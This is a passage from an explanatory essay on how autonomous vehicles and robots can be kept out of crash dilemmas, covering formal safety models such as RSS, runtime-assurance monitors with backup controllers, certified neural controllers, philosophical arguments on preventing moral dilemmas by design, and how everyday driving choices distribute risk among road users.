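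- **Correct perception:** the car measures the gap and the speeds correctly.
- **Bounded behaviour:** other road users stay within stated limits, so the car in front never brakes harder than c and never reverses.
- **Known braking:** the rear car really can brake at b.
- **Shared compliance:** everyone else responds as the rules require.

The assumption about braking is hard to satisfy when the road has patches of ice. The rear car may be on one, where it can count on only 2 m/s², while the front car is on dry tarmac and can still brake at 8 m/s². With the other figures unchanged, d rises from 83 m to 207 m. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), which examined RSS while Mobileye was using it in its test fleet, found that such variation makes it hard to guarantee safety and still leave the car enough freedom to drive. The guarantee fails in winter if the designer assumes dry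 tarmac, but always assuming ice would make the car keep such long gaps that nobody would want to use it.

### When other road users break the rules

Suppose the car in front drives into a stationary truck and stops at once. It has in effect braked far harder than c, so nothing is subtracted for its braking distance, and the rear car needs about 139 m instead of 83 m. If it is following at 83 m and brakes at 4 m/s², it will hit the wreck at about 76 km/h. (If it can brake at 8 m/s², it stops about 6 m short. The 4 m/s² is only the least that the rules demand.)

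A designer could allow for this by treating every car ahead as stationary, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the idea because traffic could not flow normally. At 30 m/s, a lane of cars 5 m long carries about 1,200 cars an hour with gaps of 83 m and about 750 with gaps of 139 m. They also consider a similar case, in which the car ahead swerves at the last moment to reveal a stopped vehicle. Even a car with very good brakes would need about 45 m to stop at this speed, they point out, which is more than the gap drivers commonly leave on highways. Their model lets the following car assume that the car ahead is itself keeping a safe distance, and they want regulators to set the numerical limits on such assumptions.

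They also acknowledge that one car can guarantee little by itself. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway, with others in front, behind and on both sides, can't rule out a crash if one of them steers into it. Designers can't forbid the situation either, because that "amounts to staying in the parking lot". This seriously weakens premise 2 of the avoidance argument, which says that designers can keep a system away from dangerous boundaries without giving up too much. On a shared road, they can do so only if the other drivers cooperate.

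A single car can guarantee that it won't cause an accident, where causing one means breaking the rules beforehand. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light and the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under the model, and it didn't have to slow down on the approach. A child hidden behind a parked car gets more protection, because the moving car has to allow for hidden pedestrians who emerge at up to an assumed speed. The guarantee doesn't cover a child who runs out faster.

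RSS includes a duty to make up for other people's mistakes. If another car breaks the rules, and a manoeuvre exists that avoids the crash without breaking the rules towards anyone else, the car must carry it out. If the only escape is to cut dangerously into the path of a third car, RSS forbids it, and the car keeps to its basic response, usually braking. The software therefore always has an instruction to follow. People may still be hurt, and the proof doesn't address whether ruling out the swerve was morally right.

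### Where avoidance runs out

Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, defined a robot as being in such a state if it will eventually collide with an obstacle whatever path it follows from there. The definition accounts for how the robot can move and how the obstacles are moving. The car that was doing 50 km/h when a child stepped out 15 m ahead was in an inevitable collision state, unless it had room to swerve.

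For the robot that can brake at 3 m/s², the region consists of all states in which it is x metres from the wall and heading towards it at more than √(6x) m/s. The region extends 6 m from the wall at 6 m/s and 24 m at 12 m/s, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. If collisions are the only harm that matters, the viability kernel is everything outside the region, so an envelope any wider than the kernel would include states in which a crash is certain.

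Trolley problems begin inside this region. A driver with no brakes and people on both tracks is already in an inevitable collision state, so a proof that some rule keeps trolleys out of such states doesn't help that driver. The driver can still choose whom to hit, but another machine in the region, like the car two feet from the wall, may have no choice.

In practice designers rarely know exactly where the region begins. The robotics researcher Steven LaValle, in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. If it can't turn round or get out, every state inside the cave belongs to the region, and so does every state outside from which it can't avoid flying in. LaValle knew of no practical way to determine accurately whether a given state is in the region. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* found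 that most approximations were either overly cautious or failed to give a proper guarantee. Its own method guaranteed safety for ever in two special cases, but the paper accepts that this isn't possible in general.

Other people's movements make the calculation harder. In an article for ERCIM News, Fraichard considers a cautious planner that treats every place an obstacle could reach as occupied. A pedestrian who can run at 3 m/s could be anywhere within 3 m after one second and within 15 m after five. With a few pedestrians on the pavement, the planner soon treats the whole street as occupied and finds no safe path. A planner that works with probabilities can still find a path, but it can only reduce the risk of a collision, not eliminate it.

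Fraichard's answer is "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing". One weaker guarantee, passive motion safety, is that the robot will be standing still if a collision happens. Several autonomous vehicles have used it. A robot can guarantee this even with a limited view and no way to predict how anything around it will move, and if every moving thing did the same, there would be no collisions. It is a good guarantee for a delivery robot among pedestrians, but a car that has stopped on a motorway is still in danger, and so are the people in the cars behind it.

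### Handing over to a simpler controller

Proofs are easiest for simple rules, but a car or an aircraft usually needs a complicated controller to do its job well. Runtime assurance lets engineers combine a complicated controller with a simple one. The complicated controller runs the machine most of the time while a monitor watches its commands, and the simple backup takes over before the machine reaches the boundary. This is called the Simplex architecture. Engineers must verify the monitor and the backup, but they can change the main controller without repeating that verification. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers should still have some independent confidence in the main controller.

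The main controller can be a human. Hobbs and colleagues recount that in May 2016 a student pilot in an American F-16 fighter passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft went into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up, which is the only manoeuvre the F-16 version has. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

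The monitor has to check the state that the next command would lead to. Suppose the robot that brakes at 3 m/s² is 20 m from the wall and moving at 10.8 m/s, and the monitor checks it every tenth of a second. The robot needs 19.4 m to stop, so it is still safe. If the main controller's next command is to hold this speed, the robot will be 18.9 m from the wall at the next check and will still need 19.4 m. The monitor must therefore reject the command and start braking now. If it waited until the robot was in an unsafe state, the backup controller would take over too late to stop the robot before it hit the wall.

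The machine stays safe because the monitor accepts a command only if the backup could still rescue the machine afterwards, so a rescue is always available when the monitor rejects a command. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses RSS this way. The backup begins the required response when the gap falls below the safe distance, and the main controller regains control only when the gap is comfortably above it.

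Real systems have to switch earlier than the point given by the simple calculation. If the brakes take 0.2 s to act, the robot travels another 2.2 m before they do. The sensors may also be slightly wrong. Hobbs and colleagues warn that if the real system differs significantly from the mathematical model, guarantees derived from it are invalid. Designers add a buffer to cover such errors.

A monitor that switches too early is also a problem. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off, losing its protection. To find an acceptable moment, a 1995 study had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to pull up. The computer therefore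 applies a limit based on what test pilots felt, as it does on Airbus aircraft, where shaking sets the angle-of-attack limit.

The rescue must also end somewhere safe. A car can stop, but an aeroplane can't, so its backup may fly it in circles at a safe height, but only until the fuel runs out. A spacecraft's backup may put it into a safe orbit. Earlier monitors for driving mainly checked for immediate dangers such as collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the monitor's task to checking whether a command would leave the vehicle able to complete its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its remaining budget.

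Two guarantees that each hold separately can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft with one backup that keeps it from hitting the ground and another that keeps it out of forbidden airspace. If both dangers arise together, the system may deal with the ground first and fly into the forbidden area. Designers can build a single backup that handles both limits, but this costs more and takes longer. Even then, they need a set of states from which the aircraft can respect both limits at once, and that set may be much smaller than the set for either limit alone.

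### Guarantees for learned controllers

A neural network can serve as the main controller without changing the proof, because the monitor checks the network's commands regardless of how it produces them. The backup can be a network too. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues replaced advance verification of the backup with checks while the system runs. The backup keeps generating rescue plans, and if a new one fails the check, the machine can follow the last plan that passed. In one of their case studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though they occasionally produced unsafe commands.

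Safety is harder to guarantee when the network also defines the boundary. For complicated machines nobody can write down a suitable function h, so researchers train a network to act as one. They sample many states and penalise the network wherever it violates the barrier condition. As *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) points out, this alone doesn't make the network a certificate of safety, because the condition may fail between the samples. Nobody can test every state either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a nearby car with six numbers, for its position, speed and acceleration in two directions. With only ten values for each number, there are a million combinations for one car and a trillion for two.

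One way to close the gaps between samples is to limit how fast the network's output can change. If the condition holds at every sample with 0.1 to spare, and the quantity can change by at most 1 per metre, the condition also holds everywhere within 10 cm of a sample. Another is to use a program that searches for counterexamples and proves that there are none. However, *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) reports that most methods assume full knowledge of the system and that the solvers they rely on scale poorly to deep networks.

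*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) presents a method that trains a controller together with a certificate proving that the system's possible paths draw closer to one another over time, so that a small disturbance dies out. To do this, it calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits on the network's output over a whole region of states, which takes less computation than an exact search. These limits can be wider than the range of outputs that actually occur, so the method may fail to certify a controller that is safe.

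All these methods need a model of the machine, and the machine can change while it is working. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) deals with a flying robot that picks up a load or meets wind. The controller learns the disturbance in flight and estimates how wrong its model may be. It keeps a larger safety margin while the uncertainty is high and lets the robot fly more freely as more data arrive. The paper proves that the robot stays safe with at least a stated probability, provided that the robot's motion and the disturbances change smoothly enough. A sudden blow, such as a collision with a bird, might not satisfy that condition.

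A probabilistic guarantee may be good enough for one robot but inadequate for a large fleet. Under a hypothetical guarantee that allowed one failure per million trips, a robot making ten trips a day could fail about once every 270 years, while a fleet making 500,000 trips a day could have a failure every two days.

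## The moral argument for preventing dilemmas by design

A proof that a robot will never have to choose between harms doesn't show that anyone ought to build robots that way. Some philosophers think people have a duty to prevent such choices, and that much of that duty falls on engineers. Their argument starts from the definition of a moral dilemma.

### Genuine dilemmas and mere uncertainty

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether someone should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is no longer in his right mind. The borrower ought to repay debts and protect people from harm, but can't do both. Few people find the case hard, though, because preventing harm matters more and the borrower can return the weapon later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a conflict is a genuine dilemma only if the agent ought to do each of two things, can do either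 but not both, and neither duty overrides the other.

William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* contains a much harder case. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie that she must choose which one of her two children may live, and that both will die if she refuses. She can't decide by ranking her duties, because she has the same duty to protect each child. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) describes a genuine dilemma as a situation in which the agent does wrong whatever she does, and in which blame or guilt would be appropriate.

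Not knowing what to do is different from facing a moral dilemma. Jean-Paul Sartre wrote of a student in occupied France who wanted to fight the Germans but whose mother depended on him for consolation. Some philosophers think he was only uncertain about the consequences, and that he ought to go if he knew he would make a real difference to the war and stay if he knew he wouldn't. Others think his duties were equally weighty and that no information would have helped. Nearly everyone accepts that ignorance can make a conflict look like a dilemma. In *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, Cholbi (2016) says the more provocative question is whether knowing more could in principle remove every apparent dilemma.

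Designers need different remedies for uncertainty and for true dilemmas. Suppose a car can't stop in time and must either hit an object in its lane or swerve towards a child on the verge, and its cameras can't distinguish whether the object is a cardboard box or another child. A better camera would solve the problem if the object is a box, because the car could identify it and stay in its lane. If the object is a child, the car would endanger a child either way, so it needs another option, such as enough room to stop.

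Some philosophers deny that genuine dilemmas exist. They argue that if an agent ought to do A and ought to do B, then the agent ought to do both, and that if the agent ought to do both, the agent must be able to. In a dilemma the agent can't do both, so the description of a dilemma is contradictory. Defenders of dilemmas reject one of these two principles. Opponents accept both and say that Sophie's only duty is to save one child or the other. Similarly, if a lifeguard can reach only one of two drowning swimmers, few people would say that she does wrong by saving only one.

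Designers can act before philosophers settle this. If a swimmer drowns, whoever runs the beach has a good reason to hire a second lifeguard, even if the first one did nothing wrong.

### Marcus's principle

The American philosopher and logician Ruth Barcan Marcus thought that dilemmas were real, and in a 1980 article, "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency", she drew a practical conclusion from them. Her argument has four steps:

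1. A set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances.
2. Rules that are consistent in this sense can still conflict in the actual world.
3. So a person can face a genuine dilemma even though there is nothing contradictory in their morality. Whatever they do, they leave a duty unmet and may rightly feel guilty.
4. We ought to act so that, if we ought to do one thing and ought to do another, we can do both.

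Suppose a man has promised to be in both Paris and London at noon. His rule, to keep every promise, is still consistent, because he could follow it in a possible world where nobody makes promises that clash. The rules "never move" and "never stand still" are inconsistent, because nobody could obey both in any possible world.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that consistency in this sense is little comfort to someone in a dilemma. An American defence lawyer must keep a client's secrets and must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. A lawyer could obey both rules in a world where clients never lied under oath, but in the actual world some do. Marcus addresses this problem in her fourth step, which is that people should try to make the actual world more like the one in which their duties don't conflict.

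The fourth step doesn't follow from the others by logic alone. Marcus connects it to them through the guilt that remains after a dilemma, which philosophers call "moral residue". Someone who has felt this guilt has a motive to arrange things to avoid another dilemma. Marino (2001), in *Moral dilemmas, collective responsibility, and moral progress*, defends an account of this kind against the objection that, if dilemmas are real, we must blame people who did their best.

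Opponents of dilemmas object that Marcus has assumed what she needs to prove, since guilt is appropriate only if the person really did something wrong. They say the appropriate feeling is regret. An army medic who amputates a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will deeply regret the pain, but she has saved his life and done no wrong. The objection may refute the claim that dilemmas exist, but it barely weakens the fourth step, because regret is also a motive. It gives the medic good reason to demand better supplies before the next battle.

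### From a duty to avoid conflict to a duty to innovate

Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and Van de Poel (2011), three philosophers at Delft University of Technology, applied the principle to engineering in *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload*. They begin with an idea from the economist Timur Kuran. An agent has several values, each of which sets a minimum standard. If none of the agent's feasible options meets all the standards, the agent suffers from "moral overload".

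For example, suppose an automated ambulance ought to reach a patient 10 km away within 12 minutes, and ought to be able to stop for a child who steps out 15 m ahead. To reach the patient in time, it must average 50 km/h. If it has the same brakes and 0.5 s reaction time as the car in the earlier example, it can stop for the child only from 43 km/h or less. Even at 43 km/h it would reach the patient two minutes late, so no speed meets both standards. If engineers cut the reaction time to 0.1 s, the ambulance can stop within 15 m from speeds up to about 53 km/h, so it can travel at 50 km/h and meet both.

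Kuran listed several ways people cope with overload. They can lower a standard just this once, avoid situations that would overload them, or revise their values. Van den Hoven and his colleagues add innovation, which gives people more options without changing their values. In their example, you feel obliged to go to your new neighbours' house-warming party, but you also have to look after your baby and can't find a babysitter. A parent in ancient Greece would have had to neglect one of these duties, but a modern parent can take a baby monitor to the party.

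Marcus's principle can be written in symbols, with O for "it ought to be that" and M for "it is feasible that":

O((OA ∧ OB) → M(A ∧ B)).

The monitor makes it possible to do both A and B, written M(A ∧ B), while each remains obligatory, written OA and OB. Van den Hoven and colleagues conclude that when people can't meet their obligations with existing technology, they ought to look for technology that lets them. Engineers in particular are responsible for ensuring that the people who use their products can do what they ought to do. The principle gives a direction to work in and may require more than anyone can achieve, since its own "ought" does not imply "can".

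A strict parent might reply that listening from next door isn't the same as being in the house, and that the monitor has made it easier to accept a slightly lower standard of care. People can often dispute whether an invention has resolved a conflict or lowered a standard. The three philosophers are confident of calling an innovation moral progress only if it improves matters on every relevant value, which is a demanding test.

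Many inventions fail that test. Nuclear power reduces greenhouse emissions but leaves waste that people must store for thousands of years. Prenatal testing can confront parents with a choice about abortion that earlier parents never had. Some problems aren't mainly technical. Higher crop yields do little for world hunger if its main cause is how food, income and land are distributed. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* adds that innovation can help when values conflict only because of the available technical options, but not when the values themselves conflict. The ambulance's duties conflict only because of its reaction time. If a dying man has asked his doctor to hide the diagnosis from his wife, and she asks the doctor for the truth, the doctor's duties conflict whatever technology is available.

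Ibo van de Poel, one of the three, later developed the idea further in a chapter that Paulo describes. In a trolley problem, the philosopher stipulates that the driver has exactly two options. Van de Poel treats real dilemmas as "ill-structured" problems, in which nobody yet knows all the options. Designers begin with their goals, develop alternatives, predict how people will behave under each, carry out the best one and revise it based on experience. He also thinks that many conflicts are between specific rules whose underlying values may be compatible. Suppose a city adopts one rule for security, to record every face on its streets, and another for privacy, to keep no identifiable pictures of innocent people. It can't follow both rules, but it might be able to respect both values with cameras that blur faces unless a court orders otherwise.

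During the COVID-19 pandemic, people often presented smartphone apps as a choice between privacy and health. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ishmaev, Dennis and van den Hoven, 2021) calls this a false dilemma. Privacy concerns led Norway, Lithuania and Germany to abandon apps that gathered data centrally. Apps that used Bluetooth to warn people who had been close to an infected person, and kept no central record, attracted noticeably more users in Europe. Their uptake is evidence that a third option existed, but not that it controlled the disease. The article also warns against treating any app as a substitute for testing and manual contact tracing.

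### Which dilemmas can design prevent?

Thomas Aquinas and the twentieth-century philosopher Alan Donagan distinguished dilemmas that people bring on themselves from those that the world imposes on them. The man who promised to be in Paris and London at noon brought his dilemma on himself if he knew that the promises clashed. Sophie had done nothing wrong when the guard forced her to choose.

Self-imposed dilemmas are the natural territory of design, because each of them begins with an act that somebody should have avoided. A company that sends its cars past a school at 50 km/h has brought the resulting emergencies on itself, and it can prevent most of them by slowing the cars down. (The wrongdoing here is the company's. The car only does what its makers built it to do.)

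Dilemmas that the world imposes are more varied. Nothing Sophie could have designed would have saved her, and a guard intent on tormenting her would have found another way. In Keeling's case, a bus swerves into a car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The carmaker can't prevent this by programming the car to drive carefully, but the highway authority could put a barrier between the lanes. The dilemma comes from outside the carmaker's control, but it may result from the authority's bad decision about the bridge. Similarly, a doctor with two patients and one ventilator may have done nothing wrong, but the government that employs her made such choices more likely if it had cut the healthcare budget, as Ishmaev and colleagues say many governments have.

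The number of dilemmas that design can prevent therefore depends on who is designing. Van den Hoven and colleagues treat Marcus's principle as a collective responsibility as well as an individual one, which greatly increases that number. Sharing the duty also makes it easier to neglect, because the carmaker can blame the authority and the authority can blame its budget. Even a society that cooperated perfectly would face some dilemmas, caused by earthquakes, new diseases and people like the guard.

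Dilemmas can also arise between people. Two ambulances approach a junction from different roads, and each crew ought to get its patient to hospital without delay. Either could go straight through if the other waited, but they can't both go at once. Neither crew faces a dilemma of its own, so applying Marcus's principle to each crew separately reveals nothing to correct. An underpass would solve the problem, but only someone responsible for both roads could build it.

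Philosophers who think that there are no world-imposed dilemmas disagree about self-imposed ones. Donagan held that when a man makes two promises he can't both keep, this reveals no deep flaw in a moral theory, because the theory had already told him not to make the second. Thomas Hill replied that morality must tell people how to act from now on, however they got into their situation. Engineers have to meet Hill's demand too. If a car is doing 50 km/h with a child 15 m ahead, it should have been going more slowly, but it can't follow that instruction now, and its software will do something in any case.

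### Germany puts prevention first

Germany's Ethics Commission of 2017 asked designers to keep critical situations from arising, but it also considered what should happen when they arise anyway. Its eighth rule states that decisions in genuine dilemmas, such as choosing between one human life and another, depend on the actual situation and so can't be standardised. In German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but isn't necessarily culpable, because a court can look back at the special circumstances. The commission thought that programmers couldn't readily turn such verdicts into general instructions written in advance.

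The commission did rule out some instructions. Cars must put human life before animals and property. They may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, or offset victims against one another. Yet the commission also said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, as long as the people who create the risk don't sacrifice others who have no part in it. Its members couldn't agree on an explanation that made these positions consistent. For example, they openly disagreed about whether a car may steer towards fewer people when several are already in imminent danger, though the commission found that this might be permissible.

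The Autonomous Driving Act, which came into force in July 2021, turned part of this into law. A self-driving vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that:

- avoids and reduces harm
- gives human life the highest priority if some harm is unavoidable
- does not weigh one life against another by personal characteristics.

The legislature left out the ban on offsetting victims, but it didn't require cars to save the greater number either. A 2022 decree filled one gap by forbidding cars to put their occupants' safety above that of people outside, as a Mercedes representative had said the company's cars would do. EU rules from the same year are similar, and they also don't specify whether a car should turn away from five people and hit one.

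Kirchmair objects that this legal silence lets manufacturers' engineers decide where a car goes when it can't stop. Kirchmair argues that the state's duty to protect life, under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, requires lawmakers to make that decision themselves and may well favour protecting the larger group.

Part of Kirchmair's case is that road users don't know beforehand which group they will be in. Suppose a car is heading for five people and can avoid them only by turning and hitting one other person. Someone equally likely to be any of the six has a 5 in 6 chance of dying if the car goes straight, and a 1 in 6 chance if it turns. Tossing a coin to decide would kill three people on average. Everyone behind such a veil of ignorance would choose to have the car turn.

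But real people aren't equally likely to be any of the six. Someone who usually walks alone on quiet streets will more often be the lone person than one of the five, and would bear more of the risk so that people at busy crossings could bear less. The commission had seen this difficulty, and justified minimising the number of victims only if the programming reduced the risk to every road user equally. Kirchmair is right that the manufacturers' rules need public scrutiny, but the calculation doesn't settle what the rule should be.

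### Avoiding dilemmas by weakening morality

An easy way to avoid dilemmas is to have fewer duties. A man who has made two conflicting promises could decide that promises don't bind him when they are inconvenient. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued against this in "Should We Avoid Moral Dilemmas?" (1998). He argued that changing a moral code to avoid dilemmas always makes it less demanding, whereas the main purpose of a code is to make people give enough weight to the interests of others. In his view, a dilemma itself adds only an effect on the agent's state of mind, and putting that first is "tantamount to an abdication of morality".

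Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and Van de Poel quote Hansson with approval. Their reply, in effect, is that engineers can prevent a dilemma by changing the situation without changing the moral code. A faster ambulance doesn't change what is owed to the patient and the child. This is a good answer but an incomplete one, because designers can also remove a dilemma without helping anyone. If a railway company took out the points, the trolley driver would have no choice to make, and the trolley would kill the five workmen. Similarly, a car that couldn't detect pedestrians would never have to choose between them, but it could still hit them.

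Someone who thinks that "ought" always implies "can" might have to accept that the railway company has satisfied Marcus's principle, since a driver who can't steer has no duty to. Van den Hoven and colleagues don't have to accept this, because they think an obligation can survive even when it is physically impossible to fulfil. The duty to spare the five therefore remains, and the company has made it harder to meet.

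Hansson's objection also applies to the rule in Mobileye's model against escaping a crash by endangering a third car. The rule may be right, but it resolves the conflict by changing the code so that one duty always overrides the other, without changing the road.

### Is the principle too obvious to matter?

Paulo doubts that any ethicist would have rejected Marcus's principle. Applied ethicists were already working to prevent real conflicts, as Norman Daniels did in health care, while others used thought experiments, such as Peter Singer's example of the drowning child. The principle concerns real dilemmas, so it does not apply to imaginary ones. Paulo also finds van de Poel's design process very similar to a method the philosopher John Dewey had already proposed, in which people form hypotheses about their ends, develop several solutions and test them.

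Van den Hoven concedes the point about thought experiments, and Paulo is probably right that the method isn't new. But people can agree on a principle and still disagree about what it requires and how much they should give up for it. The commission and Kirchmair both want fewer dilemmas, but that agreement didn't settle what a car should do in the ones that remain. Following the principle could also do harm. Van den Hoven and his colleagues admit that one can wonder whether prenatal testing complies with it, since the tests create dilemmas where there were none. Many parents would be angry to learn that engineers had withheld a test to spare them a hard choice.

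### What people might lose

Those parents might say that facing hard choices is part of being a responsible adult. A related worry is that a society which designs away moral difficulty will stop learning. Frank (2019), in *What Do We Have to Lose?*, imagines a "moral Shangri-La" in which street lighting calms people who are about to fight, shops put sustainable food at eye level, and a drug helps people imagine each victim of a distant earthquake as an individual. Everyone behaves well with little effort, but they also have less reason to doubt themselves or their community's customs, so they may become complacent and fail to notice new kinds of harm.

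Struggle sometimes leads to improvement. Nurses suffer what researchers call moral distress when they know the right thing to do but lack of time, hospital policy or a superior prevents them from doing it, and some become whistleblowers. Others burn out, or grow numb and stop noticing ethical problems. Frank rejects the worry about moral progress, but she assumes that the technology gets morality right. If its designers have made a mistake, people who have lost the habit of moral doubt may take a long time to find it.

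The worry has much less force for emergencies on the road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a driver, Bill, who is driving safely and has the right of way when Johnny, a seven-year-old on a sled, skids under his car and dies. Bill couldn't have seen him coming. He feels something like guilt, although he did nothing wrong, and most people would think less of him if he felt nothing. But nobody would leave the junction as it was so that other drivers could have the same experience. The town can learn what it needs to from one accident, then close the side street to cars and put a barrier at the bottom.

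This argument poses a difficulty for the Delft philosophers in particular, because they describe moral residue as a motor of innovation. If engineers prevented every dilemma, no residue would be left to drive innovation. Their own examples suggest that this won't happen soon, since nuclear power and prenatal testing each solved one problem and created another for people to argue about.

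## Judgements that remain inside the envelope

In ordinary driving, a car that keeps its margins and stays within its operational design domain still seems to have more than a few hard decisions to make. This counts against Premise 1 of the avoidance argument, which is that hard decisions arise almost only near dangerous boundaries.

### When the rules conflict

Suppose a driverless car stops behind a double-parked van on a two-way street. It can pass only by crossing a solid line, which the traffic rules forbid, and if it doesn't pass, it blocks the street. The weather is good, and the car's makers have mapped the street. A larger safety margin wouldn't help, because the difficulty is unrelated to how close the car is to a collision.

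The designers can write an exception that lets the car cross the line when something blocks its lane and nothing is coming. That covers most cases, but the software still has to recognise a blocked lane. From behind, a parked van may look much like a van at the end of a queue for a red light. If the car mistakes the queue for an obstruction, it will drive past the waiting traffic on the wrong side of the road.

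A Google patent addresses a similar problem, as Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, explains. An automated car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic signal. The truck may be waiting for a green light, or it may have broken down. Moving into the left lane would give the car a better view but would add some small risks. The patent gives each bad event a magnitude and multiplies it by the event's probability to get a penalty:

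| Possible event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The car loses information from its camera | 10 | 10% | 1 |
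| The car loses information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The penalties add up to 8 if the car is going straight on and 58 if it is due to turn right, so it should move only if the better view is worth more than that. The software never has to weigh one rule against another, because everything is combined into a single number, but somebody had to choose the magnitudes. In this table, hitting a pedestrian is five times as bad as a collision with an oncoming vehicle, and spoiling a right turn adds fifty times as much to the total as the risk to the pedestrian. Goodall notes that the figures are only examples.

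A police officer waving traffic through a red light is an easier case. Traffic law usually ranks an officer's signals above the lights, and designers can program the same ranking. The car still has to tell an officer from a passer-by who is directing traffic around a crash. The passer-by has no legal authority, but most drivers would follow the signals, and a car that did not might hold up an ambulance.

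Experts disagree about what a car should do in such cases. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists on automated vehicles and showed them a video of a car behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. A double yellow line prohibited overtaking, the opposite lane was empty, and the passenger had an important meeting to get to. Experts who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Only one, the group's specialist in the law on automated vehicles, explicitly said that it should stay behind. Several others thought it should overtake, because waiting would frustrate the drivers behind and a car following closely would put the cyclist under stress.

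Experts cited safety both for staying behind, which avoids a risky manoeuvre, and for overtaking, which avoids the risks that build up when traffic bunches behind a slow car. One expert wanted automated cars to obey the rules at roundabouts even where local drivers ignore them, but to depart from the speed limit where sticking to it would increase the risk. That is reasonable, but it requires judgement about which rules to follow. The answers show that informed people can watch the same few seconds of uneventful driving and disagree, but they don't show what most experts think the car should do, because the sample was small and the interviewers asked mainly what it would do.

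### Small risks, repeated a billion times

A car passing a cyclist while a lorry approaches from the other direction has to drive somewhere between them. Goodall argues that a car's position in its lane, the space it gives a pedestrian and the gap it leaves behind the vehicle ahead all carry some risk of a crash. Once software fixes these distances, any imbalance in the risks produces a corresponding imbalance in crashes.

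Take an invented example. A fleet of a million cars, each passing three cyclists a day while something is coming the other way, makes a billion passes in about eleven months. Its designers can choose between two lane positions:

| Lane position | Cyclists injured | Oncoming drivers injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer the cyclist | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Further from the cyclist | 200 | 200 | 400 |

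In a single pass, the chance of an injury is 1 in 2 million in the first position and 1 in 2.5 million in the second, which is farther from the cyclists. No passenger would notice the difference, and no car is near the edge of its operating envelope. Over a billion passes, though, choosing the second position prevents 200 injuries to cyclists and causes 100 more to drivers.

*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes this as a statistical version of the trolley problem. If a traffic situation occurs a million times, some collisions are unavoidable, even though each one was very unlikely. The question is therefore who should bear how much risk, and answering it doesn't require anyone to pick a victim. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) helped bring this question into the debate.

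The second position injures fewer people, but the extra drivers it injures might object that they never agreed to the risk. Goodall raises this objection to another Google patent, in which a car between a large truck and a small car moves towards the small car because a crash with it would be less severe. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes than truck drivers. A longer gap behind heavy vehicles could have a similar effect. If poorer people tend to own the smaller, cheaper cars, a rule intended only for safety would put more of the risk on them. The cyclists in the invented example have a stronger claim to the extra space, because they start with four times the drivers' risk and pose much less danger to others.

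Krügel and Uhl asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other road users. The middle position made a collision least likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, accepting a higher chance of a crash to make the worst crash less likely. They did much the same when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, although this increased their own risk. In a follow-up with 108 of them, 92 percent knew the middle was safest for them.

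This is more generous than earlier research suggests. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger for the greater good, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers no matter what. People may be more willing to accept a tiny extra risk than certain death. Survey respondents also give up nothing by moving a slider, and they might choose differently when buying a car.

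### A planner that distributes risk deliberately

Engineers can also build the trade-off openly into a car's software. A team at the Technical University of Munich did this in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022). At each time step, their planner generates many possible paths for the car. For each path, it estimates every road user's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1.

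The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm depends mainly on how much a collision would change a person's speed. If road users A and B have masses m_A and m_B and collide with a relative speed of u, A's speed changes by

Δv_A = u × m_B/(m_A + m_B).

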